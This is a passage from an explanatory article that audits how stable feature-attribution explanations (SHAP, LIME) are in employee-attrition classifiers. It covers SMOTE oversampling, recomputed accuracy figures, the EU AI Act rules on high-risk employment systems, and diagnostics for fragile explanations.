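The training records contain about 190 leavers and 986 stayers, so a classifier can be quite accurate even if it misses most of the leavers. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) addresses this by adding synthetic leavers. It picks a leaver, finds the most similar other leavers (usually five), chooses one at random, and creates a new record at a random point between the two.

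Suppose the first leaver earns 3,000 a month and has one year of service, while the second earns 4,000 and has three years. A point a quarter of the way from the first to the second gives an invented leaver who earns 3,250 and has 1.5 years of service. The program repeats this until there are as many leavers as stayers. For the IBM file, that takes about 800 invented leavers, more than four for each original one.

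Văduva and colleagues correctly applied SMOTE only to the training records, since oversampling the test records would have made the accuracy figures meaningless. In the oversampled training records, leaving is about as common as staying, so the scores of a classifier trained on them may overstate the real risk.

### How good were the predictions?

With SMOTE, LightGBM and XGBoost both had an accuracy of 0.874 and an F1 score of 0.448. Văduva and colleagues describe LightGBM's accuracy as strong. The two figures are enough to work out what the models actually got right, given that 47 of the 294 test employees were leavers:

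- An accuracy of 0.874 means 0.874 × 294 = 257 correct predictions and 37 errors.
- In the F1 formula, the false alarms and missed leavers (FP + FN) together make up the 37 errors. Solving 2TP / (2TP + 37) = 0.448 gives TP = 15, so the model found 15 leavers.
- It therefore missed 47 − 15 = 32 leavers, and the remaining 37 − 32 = 5 errors were false alarms.

A dummy classifier that predicts "stays" for every employee gets 247 of the 294 right, or 84.0%. The two best models got only ten more right.

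Their flags are informative, since 15 of the 20 employees each model flagged left (75%), compared with 16% of all employees. But the improvement over the dummy is only just large enough to be convincing. The models differ from the dummy only on the 20 people they flag, where they gain 15 correct answers and lose five. If each flag had an even chance of being right, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

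The larger weakness is that each model missed 32 leavers, so a company that relied on the flags would overlook about two thirds of the people who were going to resign. "Strong" is therefore a poor description of these models, and the contrast between excellent predictions and terrible explanations is smaller than it sounds.

The same calculation works for all eight models:

| Model | SMOTE | Accuracy | F1 | Leavers found (of 47) | False alarms | CIES, mean ± standard deviation |
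|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 0.837 | 0.172 | 5 | 6 | 0.936 ± 0.036 |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.850 | 0.333 | 11 | 8 | 0.772 ± 0.136 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.864 | 0.394 | 13 | 6 | 0.808 ± 0.093 |
| XGBoost | Yes | 0.874 | 0.448 | 15 | 5 | 0.761 ± 0.136 |
| LightGBM | No | 0.864 | 0.375 | 12 | 5 | 0.936 ± 0.028 |
| LightGBM | Yes | 0.874 | 0.448 | 15 | 5 | 0.700 ± 0.230 |
| CatBoost | No | 0.864 | 0.333 | 10 | 3 | 0.961 ± 0.015 |
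| CatBoost | Yes | 0.864 | 0.394 | 13 | 6 | 0.867 ± 0.061 |

The random forest without SMOTE had an accuracy of 0.837 and made one fewer correct prediction than the dummy classifier. Its explanations were among the most stable, but that stability is of little use if the model identifies hardly any of the employees who leave.

### How stable were the reasons?

SMOTE lowered the average CIES score of all four models. LightGBM's fell the most, from 0.936 to 0.700, and its scores became far more uneven, with the standard deviation rising from 0.028 to 0.230. With SMOTE, LightGBM found 15 leavers instead of 12, with the same number of false alarms. Three more people in one test set is a small gain, and another random split of the records could easily erase it.

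LightGBM's scores with SMOTE ran from 0.0 to 0.89. Văduva and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 employees scored near zero, but the average and standard deviation limit how many could have scored exactly 0. If k of 100 people score 0 and the average is 0.700, the standard deviation must be at least 0.700 × √(k / (100 − k)). Ten zeros would require 0.233, slightly more than the reported 0.230. Between one and nine people therefore scored exactly 0, which is a wide range for a company deciding whether it can review such cases by hand.

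With SMOTE, LightGBM and XGBoost had identical accuracy, F1 scores, hits and false alarms, so there was no performance reason to choose one over the other. Their average stability differed by 0.061, but this difference is uncertain because Văduva and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.689 to 0.754 for LightGBM and 0.743 to 0.795 for XGBoost). The difference in spread (0.230 against 0.136) is more notable. The difference between LightGBM with and without SMOTE is much clearer because the interval without SMOTE lies entirely above 0.92.

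Checking for unstable predictions would have missed most of the fragile explanations. Văduva and colleagues measured how much each person's predicted probability moved when they added the noise, and compared this with the CIES score. The rank correlation between prediction stability and explanation stability, averaged over all their datasets, was 0.72 for random forests but only 0.33 for LightGBM, so LightGBM's reasons could change a lot while the predicted probability barely moved.

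The other two datasets in the study suggest that SMOTE isn't always this harmful. One contains 7,043 customers of a telecommunications company, of whom 26.5% cancelled their contracts. The other is German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants, 30% of them bad risks. The following figures are averages over the four models:

| Dataset | Share in the rarer class | Invented cases per original one | Change in mean CIES with SMOTE |
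|---|---|---|---|
| Employee attrition | 16.1% | 4.2 | −0.135 |
| Customer churn | 26.5% | 1.8 | −0.020 |
| German Credit | 30% | 1.3 | −0.009 |

The explanations worsened most where SMOTE generated the most synthetic cases, but three datasets that also differ in many other ways are too few to establish a rule. SMOTE lowered the average score in nine of the 12 pairs of models and raised it in three, including XGBoost on German Credit, where it rose from 0.894 to 0.910. Văduva and colleagues suspect that LightGBM's way of growing trees is particularly sensitive to synthetic cases near the decision boundary, though they didn't test this directly.

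On the churn data, SMOTE lowered the accuracy of all four models and raised the F1 score of only two.

Of the eight attrition models, LightGBM without SMOTE looks like the most sensible choice. It found 12 leavers with five false alarms, and its average CIES was 0.936, though that score applies only to SHAP explanations. When Văduva and colleagues used LIME to explain the four models trained without SMOTE, LightGBM's average on the employee records fell to 0.524, the lowest of the four. LIME's random sampling may account for much of the difference. If a company audited the model with SHAP and then installed a dashboard that uses LIME, the audit would not show whether the dashboard's explanations were stable.

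### What a real audit would add

Văduva and colleagues scored the explanations for a random 100 of the 294 test employees. LightGBM with SMOTE flagged only 20 of the 294 as likely to leave, so the sample probably included about seven flagged employees. The other 93 or so explanations were for employees the model expected to stay, and few managers would read those. The study doesn't report whether the very low scores belonged to flagged employees, which is the first thing an employer would need to know. At the speeds the study gives, scoring all 294 would have taken less than half a minute.

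Each result also comes from a single trained model. SMOTE involves random choices, and so does training XGBoost with the study's settings, because each tree uses a random 80% of the records and features. LightGBM's drop to 0.700 could be typical or partly bad luck. Repeating the oversampling and training ten times would show which, and would take little time on a file this small.

The study gives three different averages for LightGBM with SMOTE (0.700, 0.690 and 0.722). One chart's title also gives the number of people as 50, while its caption gives 100. All three averages lie within the confidence interval, so they may come from different random samples. The fall after SMOTE is more than 0.2 with any of them, but it isn't clear which run produced the range of 0.0 to 0.89.

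Văduva and colleagues conclude that random forests and CatBoost scored at least 0.87 in every setting, but they report 0.772 for the random forest on the employee records with SMOTE. This inconsistency is more serious because an HR department that chose a random forest based on the paper's conclusion and then oversampled its data could get much less stable reasons than it expected.

The study's significance tests compare two scoring formulas, so they don't show whether one model is more stable than another or whether SMOTE made a difference.

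The attributions have no stated units, which made the Lipschitz scores hard to compare and could also badly mislead a manager. A contribution of 0.1 means ten percentage points if the explanation is in probabilities, but about one percentage point if it is in log-odds and the employee's risk is 10%.

### From a fragile reason to a manager's decision

A hypothetical employee, Carla, illustrates the effect of a fragile reason. The classifier gives her a 61% risk of leaving, compared with an average of 16%. For simplicity, it uses only three features. The payroll system rounds monthly pay to the nearest 100, so her recorded 3,000 could be anything from 2,950 to 3,050. The classifier's predicted risk changes abruptly at 3,015.

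| | Low pay | Overtime | Time since promotion | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below 3,015 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 61% |
| Pay above 3,015 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 57% |

An auditor makes 200 copies of Carla's record with pay spread evenly over the possible range. In about 70 of them, pay is above 3,015 and overtime becomes the main reason. Carla's CIES is 0.82. In one chart, Văduva and colleagues shade scores above 0.8 as high credibility, so Carla's explanation would count as highly credible even though the main reason changes in about 35% of the copies.

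Carla's manager can raise Carla's pay, hire someone to take over her extra hours, or support her for promotion, but has the budget for only one of these. If the dashboard shows only "main reason: low pay", the manager will probably offer money. If payroll had recorded Carla's exact salary of, say, 3,020, the dashboard would have pointed to her working hours instead. In both cases the manager would believe she was responding to something the system had detected about Carla.

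Giving Carla a raise she didn't particularly want is a fairly harmless mistake. It is worse if the manager thinks the problem is solved and stops asking. Giving raises mainly to people with high risk scores can also create pay differences unrelated to anyone's work, which may be hard to justify to a colleague who does the same job.

The flag can also do damage. A manager who expects Carla to leave may give a promotion or training place to somebody else. If she resigns as a result, the prediction will be recorded as correct, and the next version of the model will learn from it. Five of the 20 people LightGBM flagged in the study had no intention of leaving, at least in IBM's invented data, and would have faced the same treatment.

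It would be more useful to tell the manager that low pay and overtime both raise Carla's score and that the data can't show which matters more. The manager would then know that she needs to talk with Carla about both.

### Why a stable reason still isn't a cause

Even if payroll corrected its records and Carla's explanation became perfectly stable, it would still only describe how the classifier calculated her score. According to the headline of Udinmwen's article, an AI model reveals why healthcare workers leave their jobs, but predicting resignations, however accurately, doesn't by itself establish why they happen.

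An invented company with 1,000 employees shows why. Some of its teams are badly understaffed, which the personnel system doesn't record. People in those teams work more overtime, and they are more likely to leave because the work is chaotic. The overtime itself makes no difference to anyone:

| Team | Overtime | Employees | Leavers | Share who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understaffed | Yes | 160 | 64 | 40% |
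| Understaffed | No | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Other | Yes | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Other | No | 720 | 72 | 10% |

Suppose a classifier's only input is whether someone works overtime. Of the 240 people who work overtime, 72 leave, so it predicts a 30% chance of leaving for each of them. Of the other 760, 88 leave, so it predicts 11.6%. The average prediction is 16%. SHAP therefore gives overtime an attribution of 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 for someone who works overtime. This number is exact, stays the same on every rerun, and correctly describes the classifier.

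If the company bans overtime, the classifier predicts that only 28 of those 240 people will leave, but 72 still will, because their teams are as understaffed as before. The classifier's predictions were accurate before the ban because overtime was linked to understaffing. The ban breaks that link, so overtime is no longer a useful predictor of who will leave.

Adding more features can help, but it can also cause the opposite error. Suppose long hours drive people away by making them dissatisfied, and the classifier also has each employee's satisfaction score. Satisfaction is then the better predictor, so the explanation may attribute the prediction almost entirely to satisfaction and hardly at all to overtime. A manager would conclude that the hours don't matter, even though cutting them would help. Choosing which features to include requires knowing how they influence one another, which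 can't be determined from the classifier's accuracy.

The order of events matters too. An employee who has already accepted another job may stop volunteering for projects. A low involvement score would then predict resignation well, but only because the employee had already decided to leave. Getting the employee to join another project wouldn't reverse that decision.

Even the model's own prediction may not change by the amount the attribution suggests. Carla's attribution for low pay is 0.20, but this compares her pay with other employees' pay, not with what she would earn after a raise her manager can afford. According to the model, a raise from 3,000 to 3,020 would cut her risk of leaving by four percentage points. If the prediction next changes at 4,000, a further raise to 3,900 would have no effect on it. Managers should not believe either result. A promotion is even harder to simulate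 because it usually changes pay, job level, hours and responsibilities together, while an attribution credits each feature separately.

An employer can check the last problem by running the classifier on the changed record. This is easy, but it shows only what the classifier would predict. To find out whether a measure keeps people, the employer has to compare employees who received it with similar employees who didn't, ideally chosen at random. For example, it could offer reduced overtime to half of the flagged employees and compare how many in each half leave over the next year.

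Such a trial needs about 290 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share who leave. LightGBM with SMOTE flagged about 7% of the test employees, so a company would need a workforce of roughly 8,600 to fill both groups. Smaller employers can pool results with others or rely on published trials. Even a successful trial measures an average effect, and Carla may be an exception. The simplest way to find out what would keep her is to ask her, provided she can answer without harming her chances at the company.

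### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act lists certain uses of AI in employment as high-risk. They include systems for making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour. The list therefore covers promotion, one of the options Carla's manager has. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that decisions on pay are covered too. A lasting change to Carla's hours would probably count as a change to her terms of work.

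Whether a workplace tool is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, and the Commission's draft also makes clear that not every such tool qualifies. A program that forecasts how many nurses a hospital will need next year, without scoring individuals, would probably fall outside the list. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. It is hard to see how scoring a person's risk of resigning would not count as profiling.

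Leaving the final decision to a manager doesn't necessarily change the system's classification. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, says the key question is whether the system materially influences employment decisions. An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq gives systematic reliance on "automated risk flags" as one example, and a dashboard that tells managers who is likely to resign fairly fits that term. How managers use the flags in practice therefore matters as much as the formal procedure.

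These guidelines may still change, and they aren't binding. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June.

The Act's rules for high-risk employment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

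The postponement doesn't suspend other rules. The AI Act already bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An attrition tool that inferred frustration from employees' voices would be illegal whatever safeguards the employer added. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies to the personnel records and to the scores calculated from them.

The quality of individual reasons will matter more once the high-risk rules apply. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal effects for them, or affects them in a similarly significant way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no minimum standard for how stable the reasons must be. But if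 Carla lost a promotion because of her risk score, and the main reason for that score depended on how payroll rounds her salary, her employer would struggle to give her an explanation that was both clear and true.

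## Finding warning signs and causes of fragile explanations

Checking everyone's explanation takes time. The figures organisations already have, such as the model's accuracy and each person's predicted probability, don't reliably show which explanations are fragile, though one of them can help an auditor decide whom to check first. After finding a fragile explanation, the auditor also needs to know its cause. More computing time will help if the explainer is noisy, but not if the model's output changes abruptly near the person's values.

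### Accuracy and F1

Văduva and colleagues plotted F1 against average CIES for their 24 models and saw no systematic relationship. Calculating the correlations from their results gives a slightly more interesting picture:

| Models | Correlation between F1 and average CIES |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.17 |
| Customer churn (8) | 0.16 |
| German Credit (8) | −0.44 |
| Employee attrition (8) | −0.63 |

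With only eight models per dataset, even a correlation of −0.63 could be due to chance. SMOTE probably explains part of the correlation, since it raised F1 and lowered stability on the employee records. But these results give no evidence that better classifiers produce more stable explanations. Two of the attrition models had the same F1 of 0.333 but average CIES scores of 0.772 and 0.961.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, a larger benchmark covering 32 datasets, found a similar pattern. It measures how much explanations change when the input changes slightly, so higher values are worse. For records that all the models classified correctly, Kernel SHAP averaged 1.05 where F1 was between 0.50 and 0.55, and 1.40 where it was above 0.95. LIME's average rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

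The F1 bands contain different datasets, so this doesn't mean that improving a model makes its explanations worse. Datasets in the higher bands often had explanations spread over more features, and the paper suggests that the number of features may be the real influence. Sampling could add to the effect. Kernel SHAP used 200 samples per explanation whether a dataset had four features or 1,776, so its estimates were probably noisier on datasets with many features.

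Knowing that a particular prediction is correct doesn't help much either. For records that all the models got wrong, Kernel SHAP's averages in the same two bands were 0.89 and 1.46.

### Confidence

Confident predictions do not always have more stable explanations than uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues reran the explainer on fixed models and compared people with a predicted probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 with people between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally differed more between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, however, explanations of the confident predictions were sometimes less stable, for several kinds of model.

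A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. In German Credit, the model gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no feature was among the top three reasons in more than three of the five runs. For the median applicant, three features were among the top three reasons in at least four runs.

A confident prediction can also leave SHAP little to divide among the features. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit had serious payment problems, so a model that predicts a 2% risk for someone is both confident and close to the average. The attributions then add up to less than five percentage points, and small errors can easily change their order. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small attributions might explain their result, but they didn't test this.

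### Steady predictions

The most promising warning sign that takes little compute is how much the prediction changes when the record changes slightly. Văduva and colleagues found rank correlations between prediction stability and CIES of 0.72 for random forests, 0.44 for XGBoost, 0.38 for CatBoost and 0.33 for LightGBM.

Suppose an auditor checks only the 10% of people with the least steady predictions. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, these numbers imply that the auditor would find about half of the 10% with the least stable explanations for a random forest, but less than a quarter of them for LightGBM. A random selection would find a tenth. Auditors therefore have good reason to start with people whose predictions are unsteady, but checking only those people would miss many of the least stable explanations.

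Ben's attributions can change even when his prediction stays the same. Suppose his classifier were changed slightly to give longer-serving employees who work overtime a score of 0.9 instead of 0.7. Ben would then score 0.9 both before and after his length of service rose from 1.9 to 2 years. But his attributions, compared with the same eight-year colleague, would change from 0.4 for length of service and 0.4 for overtime to 0 and 0.8. They change because SHAP also runs the model on a version of Ben without overtime, and that version's score falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

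### Near-ties

The simplest cause of a changed main reason is that two reasons were almost equally strong. Suppose the stronger reason's attribution minus the weaker one's is normally distributed with mean D and standard deviation s. The order reverses when this difference is negative, which happens with probability Φ(−D/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| D/s | One run reverses the usual order | Two runs disagree with each other |
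|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

For the German Credit applicant with the 94% risk, for example, the two strongest reasons were savings, with a median attribution of 0.055, and the state of the checking account, with 0.050. Over five runs, the attribution for savings ranged from 0.028 to 0.065 and the one for the checking account from 0.025 to 0.065. For five normally distributed values, a range this wide suggests a standard deviation of about 0.016 or 0.017 for each attribution. If the noise in the two attributions is independent, s is about 0.023, D/s is about 0.2, and the two reasons swap order in roughly 42% of runs.

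Measuring s directly from the differences is safer, because the noise in two attributions often isn't independent. For example, two attributions might be 0.10 and 0.08, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. If they vary independently, their order reverses 24% of the time. If one always rises by as much as the other falls, their order reverses 31% of the time. If they always rise and fall together by the same amount, their order never reverses.

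The formula applies to any source of noise, including altering records, rerunning the explainer and retraining the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tested it with retrained models on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. The formula was accurate where D was at least half of s. For pairs with D/s between 0.5 and 1, it predicted a reversal rate of 22.7%, and the actual rate was 22.9%. For pairs with D/s below 0.5, it predicted 40%, but only 18% reversed. Exact ties may be one reason, since two features that a model ignores both get zero and neither overtakes the other.

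The formula also fails when the noise is far from normally distributed. Ben's attributions, for example, have only two values, one on each side of the two-year step. In such cases an auditor should count the reversals instead.

### Small attributions

If all of a person's attributions are small, ordinary noise can reorder the whole list. A prediction close to the average doesn't prove that they are small, because large positive and negative attributions can also cancel out. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by adding up the absolute values of the attributions and comparing the total with the noise. If the total is 0.40 and the noise is 0.01, one feature can still be clearly the main reason. If the total is 0.04 spread over ten features, the same noise is larger than the average absolute attribution of 0.004.

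### Tree splits close to the person's values

A decision tree's output is constant between its split points and jumps when a value crosses one. Large models have many split points. The XGBoost models in the CIES study had 200 trees with up to 31 splits each, which allows up to 6,200 splits, or an average of 200 for each of the 31 features in the employee records. Almost everyone is therefore close to a split on some feature, so the size of the jump in attributions there matters more than being close to a split.

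Random forests limit the damage from any one split. With 200 trees voting equally, crossing a split in one tree can change the predicted probability by at most half a percentage point. Boosted trees add up their outputs and have no such limit. Văduva and colleagues likewise attribute the stability of their random forests to smoother decision boundaries, though they didn't test this separately. The protection is incomplete because many trees may split at the same point, and the resulting changes in probability then add up.

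An auditor can find an important split by moving one feature in small steps through its range of realistic errors and recording the prediction and the main attributions at each step. A sudden jump shows where the split is. Some jumps appear only when two features change together, so the test is worth repeating with pairs of the top features.

### Rare classes and invented cases

When one class is rare, parts of the model may depend on very few people. If a tree sorts six employees into the same final group and three of them left, it predicts a 50% risk for anyone else in that group. If one of the three had stayed, the prediction would be 33%. An auditor can count the real leavers in the groups that decide a person's score, then retrain the model on random resamples of the records to see whether the main reason stays the same.

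In the attrition audit, SMOTE lowered the average stability of all four kinds of model. One possible cause, which the CIES study didn't examine, is that SMOTE creates fractional values. Satisfaction scores in the IBM file are whole numbers from 1 to 4, but an invented leaver halfway between a 2 and a 3 has a score of 2.5. No real employee has a fractional score, so the model can learn to associate fractions with leaving. The audit then adds noise to real employees' records, which makes their scores fractional and so makes them resemble the invented leavers.

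If this is what happened, part of the instability comes from records that can't occur. It would also help explain why SMOTE did so little harm on German Credit, where most features are categories and received no noise. An easy test is to round the altered copies to permitted values and score them again. If the scores recover, the fractional values were responsible.

### Why correlated features swap places

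Pay and job level usually rise together, so a model can often use either one to make nearly the same predictions. In boosted trees, a feature with a small early advantage can keep it. If the first tree splits on pay, the next trees fit the errors that remain, and job level is less useful for predicting those errors. With a slightly different sample, the first tree might have split on job level instead.

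Caraker and colleagues calculate that, under simplified assumptions, the first chosen of two correlated features has 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. A correlation of 0.9 gives a ratio of 5.3. The effect was much smaller in their simulations, where the first feature had 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the other, depending on tree depth. Random forests build each tree independently, so such advantages tend to average out.

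Their main result is a theorem about global rankings. Write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value over many people. The theorem uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

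This is a much stricter kind of stability than an explanation that barely changes. The theorem states that no ranking can have all three properties if correlated features come out in opposite orders in different models. The proof is short:

1. Take two features j and k, and two models f and f′, such that j is more important in f and k is more important in f′.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Suppose it is j.
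3. A stable ranking then puts j first for f′ as well.
4. A ranking that is faithful to f′ has to put k first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts k first in step 2, the same contradiction arises with f.

Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The proof is correct but almost obvious, since a single list can't match two models that disagree. Steps 2 to 4 don't use correlation. The main question is when the two models in step 1 exist.

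They answer it with a symmetry argument. Two features are interchangeable if swapping their columns leaves the statistical pattern of the data unchanged. For any model that relies more on the first feature, swapping the two features' roles gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. If training involves chance and doesn't favour either feature, each is equally likely to rank higher. They acknowledge that one step, ruling out exact ties, is informal.

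Correlation alone doesn't make the ranking of two features unstable, because real features are rarely interchangeable. In a set of tumour measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. In LendingClub loan records, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important. The paper's opening claim that ranking collinear features is a coin flip is therefore too broad.

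It is also unclear how different two features must be to avoid the problem. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the paper reports reversals in 48% of cases in one simulation and none in another.

The theorem still allows a single model to be explained. A bank that keeps the same model can rank its features completely and faithfully. The conflict arises only if the same ranking has to remain correct after retraining. One way to avoid it is to give up completeness and allow ties, which Caraker and colleagues do by averaging importance over many models.

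### What the random seed changed

Caraker and colleagues often describe their experiments as retraining with a different seed, but in many of them the seed changed more than the training. For the tumour data, each seed also determined which records were used for training and which were explained. With this setup, 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, meaning that their order reversed more than 10% of the time. When the training and test records stayed the same and the seed controlled only which random 80% of records each tree used, the number fell by more than a third, to 102.

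Without random sampling, the 50 XGBoost models were identical. The paper says XGBoost samples 80% of the records by default, but sampling is off unless the user turns it on. The paper's example code changes only the seed, so an auditor who copies it will train 25 copies of one model. The differences between features won't vary across those copies, and the program will classify every pair as stable. To avoid this, the auditor has to turn sampling on first.

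The recommended test can also pass pairs of features whose order is unreliable. It divides the average difference between two features by its standard error, and treats a result of at least 1.96 as evidence that their order is reliable. But this shows only that the average difference probably isn't zero. According to the flip formula, a pair that just passes with five models would still change order in 19% of new models. With 25 models, a pair can pass even if it would change order in 35% of new models, because more models make it easier to detect a small difference. D/s itself is a better measure. It has to be at least 1.64 for a reversal rate below 5%.

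### What the survey counted

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, this time with random sampling of records and features, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value over a fixed set of up to 500 records. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

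The word "any" makes this criterion easy to meet. A dataset with 100 features can have hundreds of correlated pairs, many of them near the bottom of the ranking, which people ignore. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest. Datasets with more features may have more serious problems, but they also have many more chances to be counted as unstable.

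The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. It gives the chance of detecting one as 60% in one place and 32% in another. Both figures are consistent with a true reversal rate of exactly 10%, which gives a 61% chance of at least two reversals in 20 models and a 32% chance of at least three. The 32% figure is the relevant one because only three or more reversals count as "more than 10%".

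Chance can also make a dataset look less stable than it is. A pair with a true reversal rate of 5% will show three or more reversals about 7.5% of the time. If a dataset has 30 such pairs and they behave independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one will make the dataset count as unstable. The survey could therefore overestimate the problem as well as underestimate it. It still shows that rankings of correlated features often change after retraining, but 68% isn't the share of people whose main reason would change.

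### From global rankings to individual reasons

Caraker and colleagues argue that individual explanations are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones. The first half of their argument is sound, because global importance is an average over people, and the variance of an average can't exceed the average of the individual variances. If retraining raises one person's attribution and lowers another's, the changes partly cancel out in the global figure. For a fixed group of people, the size of an attribution therefore varies between models at least as much for individuals, on average, as it does globally.

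The second half of the argument, about the order of the reasons, also requires D to be the same for individuals as for the global ranking, because the chance of a reversal depends on D as well as s. That assumption is often false. Suppose half the staff have attributions of 0.50 for pay and 0.05 for overtime, while the other half have 0.05 and 0.48. The global averages are 0.275 and 0.265, so D is only 0.01. If retraining shifts the difference by the same amount for everyone, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the global order reverses 42% of the time. For each individual, D is more than eight times s, so the main reason almost never changes.

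An unstable global ranking is thus a reason to check individual decisions, but a global ranking, stable or not, doesn't show whether the main reasons for those decisions are stable. An auditor who has already trained the models can apply the flip formula to each person's attributions with little extra work.

### Diagnosing one fragile explanation

Several causes can be at work in the same case. Carla's explanation from the attrition audit is a useful example, because her main reason changed from low pay to overtime in about 35% of the altered copies. It makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks:

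1. **Check the copies.** Each one should be a possible record.
2. **Rerun the explainer on the original record.** Twenty runs with new random draws are enough for a first look. If Carla's attributions barely move, sampling noise isn't the cause.
3. **Compare the attributions with the noise.** Carla's add up to 0.45, so they aren't small. But low pay leads overtime by only 0.03, so even a slight shift between them would change the main reason.
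4. **Move one feature at a time.** As her pay rises from 2,950 to 3,050 in small steps, nothing happens until 3,015. There, low pay drops by 0.12 and overtime gains 0.08. The difference between them shifts by 0.20, so the order would have reversed even if low pay had led by 0.19. The split is therefore the main cause, and the near-tie is secondary.
5. **Check whether two features exchange credit.** Together, low pay and overtime fall only from 0.37 to 0.33, so most of what one loses goes to the other. If the two are strongly correlated in the training data, that may be why. Otherwise, the model probably treats overtime differently depending on pay, as Ben's classifier did with length of service.
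6. **Retrain the model.** Train about 20 versions with random sampling on, then 20 more without SMOTE, and repeat step 4 on each. If nearly all of them jump close to 3,015, the records probably contain a real pattern there, such as the edge of a pay grade. If only a few do, the jump is an accident of training. If it appears only with SMOTE, the invented leavers are the likely cause, and the auditor can count how many real leavers earned about that much.

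## Making explanations more stable without making them less faithful

An explanation can be stable without describing the model. The program that prints "short service" for every employee would score higher than SHAP on stability. Anyone who makes fragile explanations more stable therefore has to check that the new ones still describe the model.

### Perfect scores for empty explanations

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, demonstrate the trap with their own benchmark. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) starts from the average distance Δ that an explanation moves under small changes, and converts it into 1/(1 + Δ). A score of 1 means no movement. One version of the index measures how much explanations change from one moment to the next in a time series. The researchers applied it to a real attribution method and to two that ignore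 the case at hand. They also measured how well each method's top-ranked features predicted the outcome, using R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average:

| Explanation | ERI over time | R² of the top features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, a real method | 0.205 | 0.87 |
| The same average attributions every time | 1.000 | 0.23 |
| A constant | 1.000 | 0.00 |

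The main benchmark also includes mutual information and HSIC, two general measures of statistical dependence. Both reach nearly the maximum score by construction, and Sengupta and colleagues report reference values for them instead of measured movements. MCIR, the top-ranked method, also has zero movement by construction, so these scores aren't evidence that any of the three explains a model better than SHAP does.

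Another weakness is that random attributions can get a higher ERI than SHAP. On Norwegian electricity data, their drift over time was 0.0061, compared with 0.8752 for SHAP, which gives them an ERI of 0.994 and SHAP an ERI of 0.533.

A milder form of the trap occurs within SHAP. Comparing each person with every training record is slow, so users often group the records into clusters with the k-means algorithm and compare each person with only the cluster averages. When Hwang and colleagues tested this with 100 clusters, repeated runs agreed closely because the averages barely changed. But on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the explanations, depending on the kind of model, had a different top three from the explanations based on all the training data.

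The figures for neural networks need some caution because the networks' outputs differed between the two sets of runs, by as much as 22 percentage points for one network. The decision tree didn't have this problem, but its result was just as bad. Its top three differed from the full-data reference in 89% of comparisons using cluster averages, but in only 6% using randomly chosen records.

This can happen with Ben's classifier. Suppose the background consists of ten colleagues with eight years' service, six of whom work overtime. When Ben is compared with all ten, his length of service gets 0.32 and his overtime 0.12. K-means could condense the ten into one colleague with an average overtime value of 0.6, which the procedure of Hwang and colleagues would round to 1. Because Ben and this colleague both work overtime, Ben's overtime now gets 0 and disappears from his explanation on every run.

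### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The most direct test uses a model with a known formula, such as f = 3x₁ + x₂, and includes a third feature that the model ignores. If all three features are 2 and their background averages are 0, the attributions should be 6, 2 and 0. An explainer fails the test if it attributes more to the third feature than sampling noise can explain.

Sengupta and colleagues ran a version of this test with five simulated variables, two of which mattered more than the rest. Two gradient-based methods ranked the variables correctly. Their rank correlation with the true order was 0.894, the highest value possible when three of the five true ranks are tied and the explanation has no ties.

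A method that works on a simple formula may still fail on a real classifier. A sample size that is large enough for three features may be far too small for 30. The test model should therefore have about as many features as the real one, with similar correlations and some interactions.

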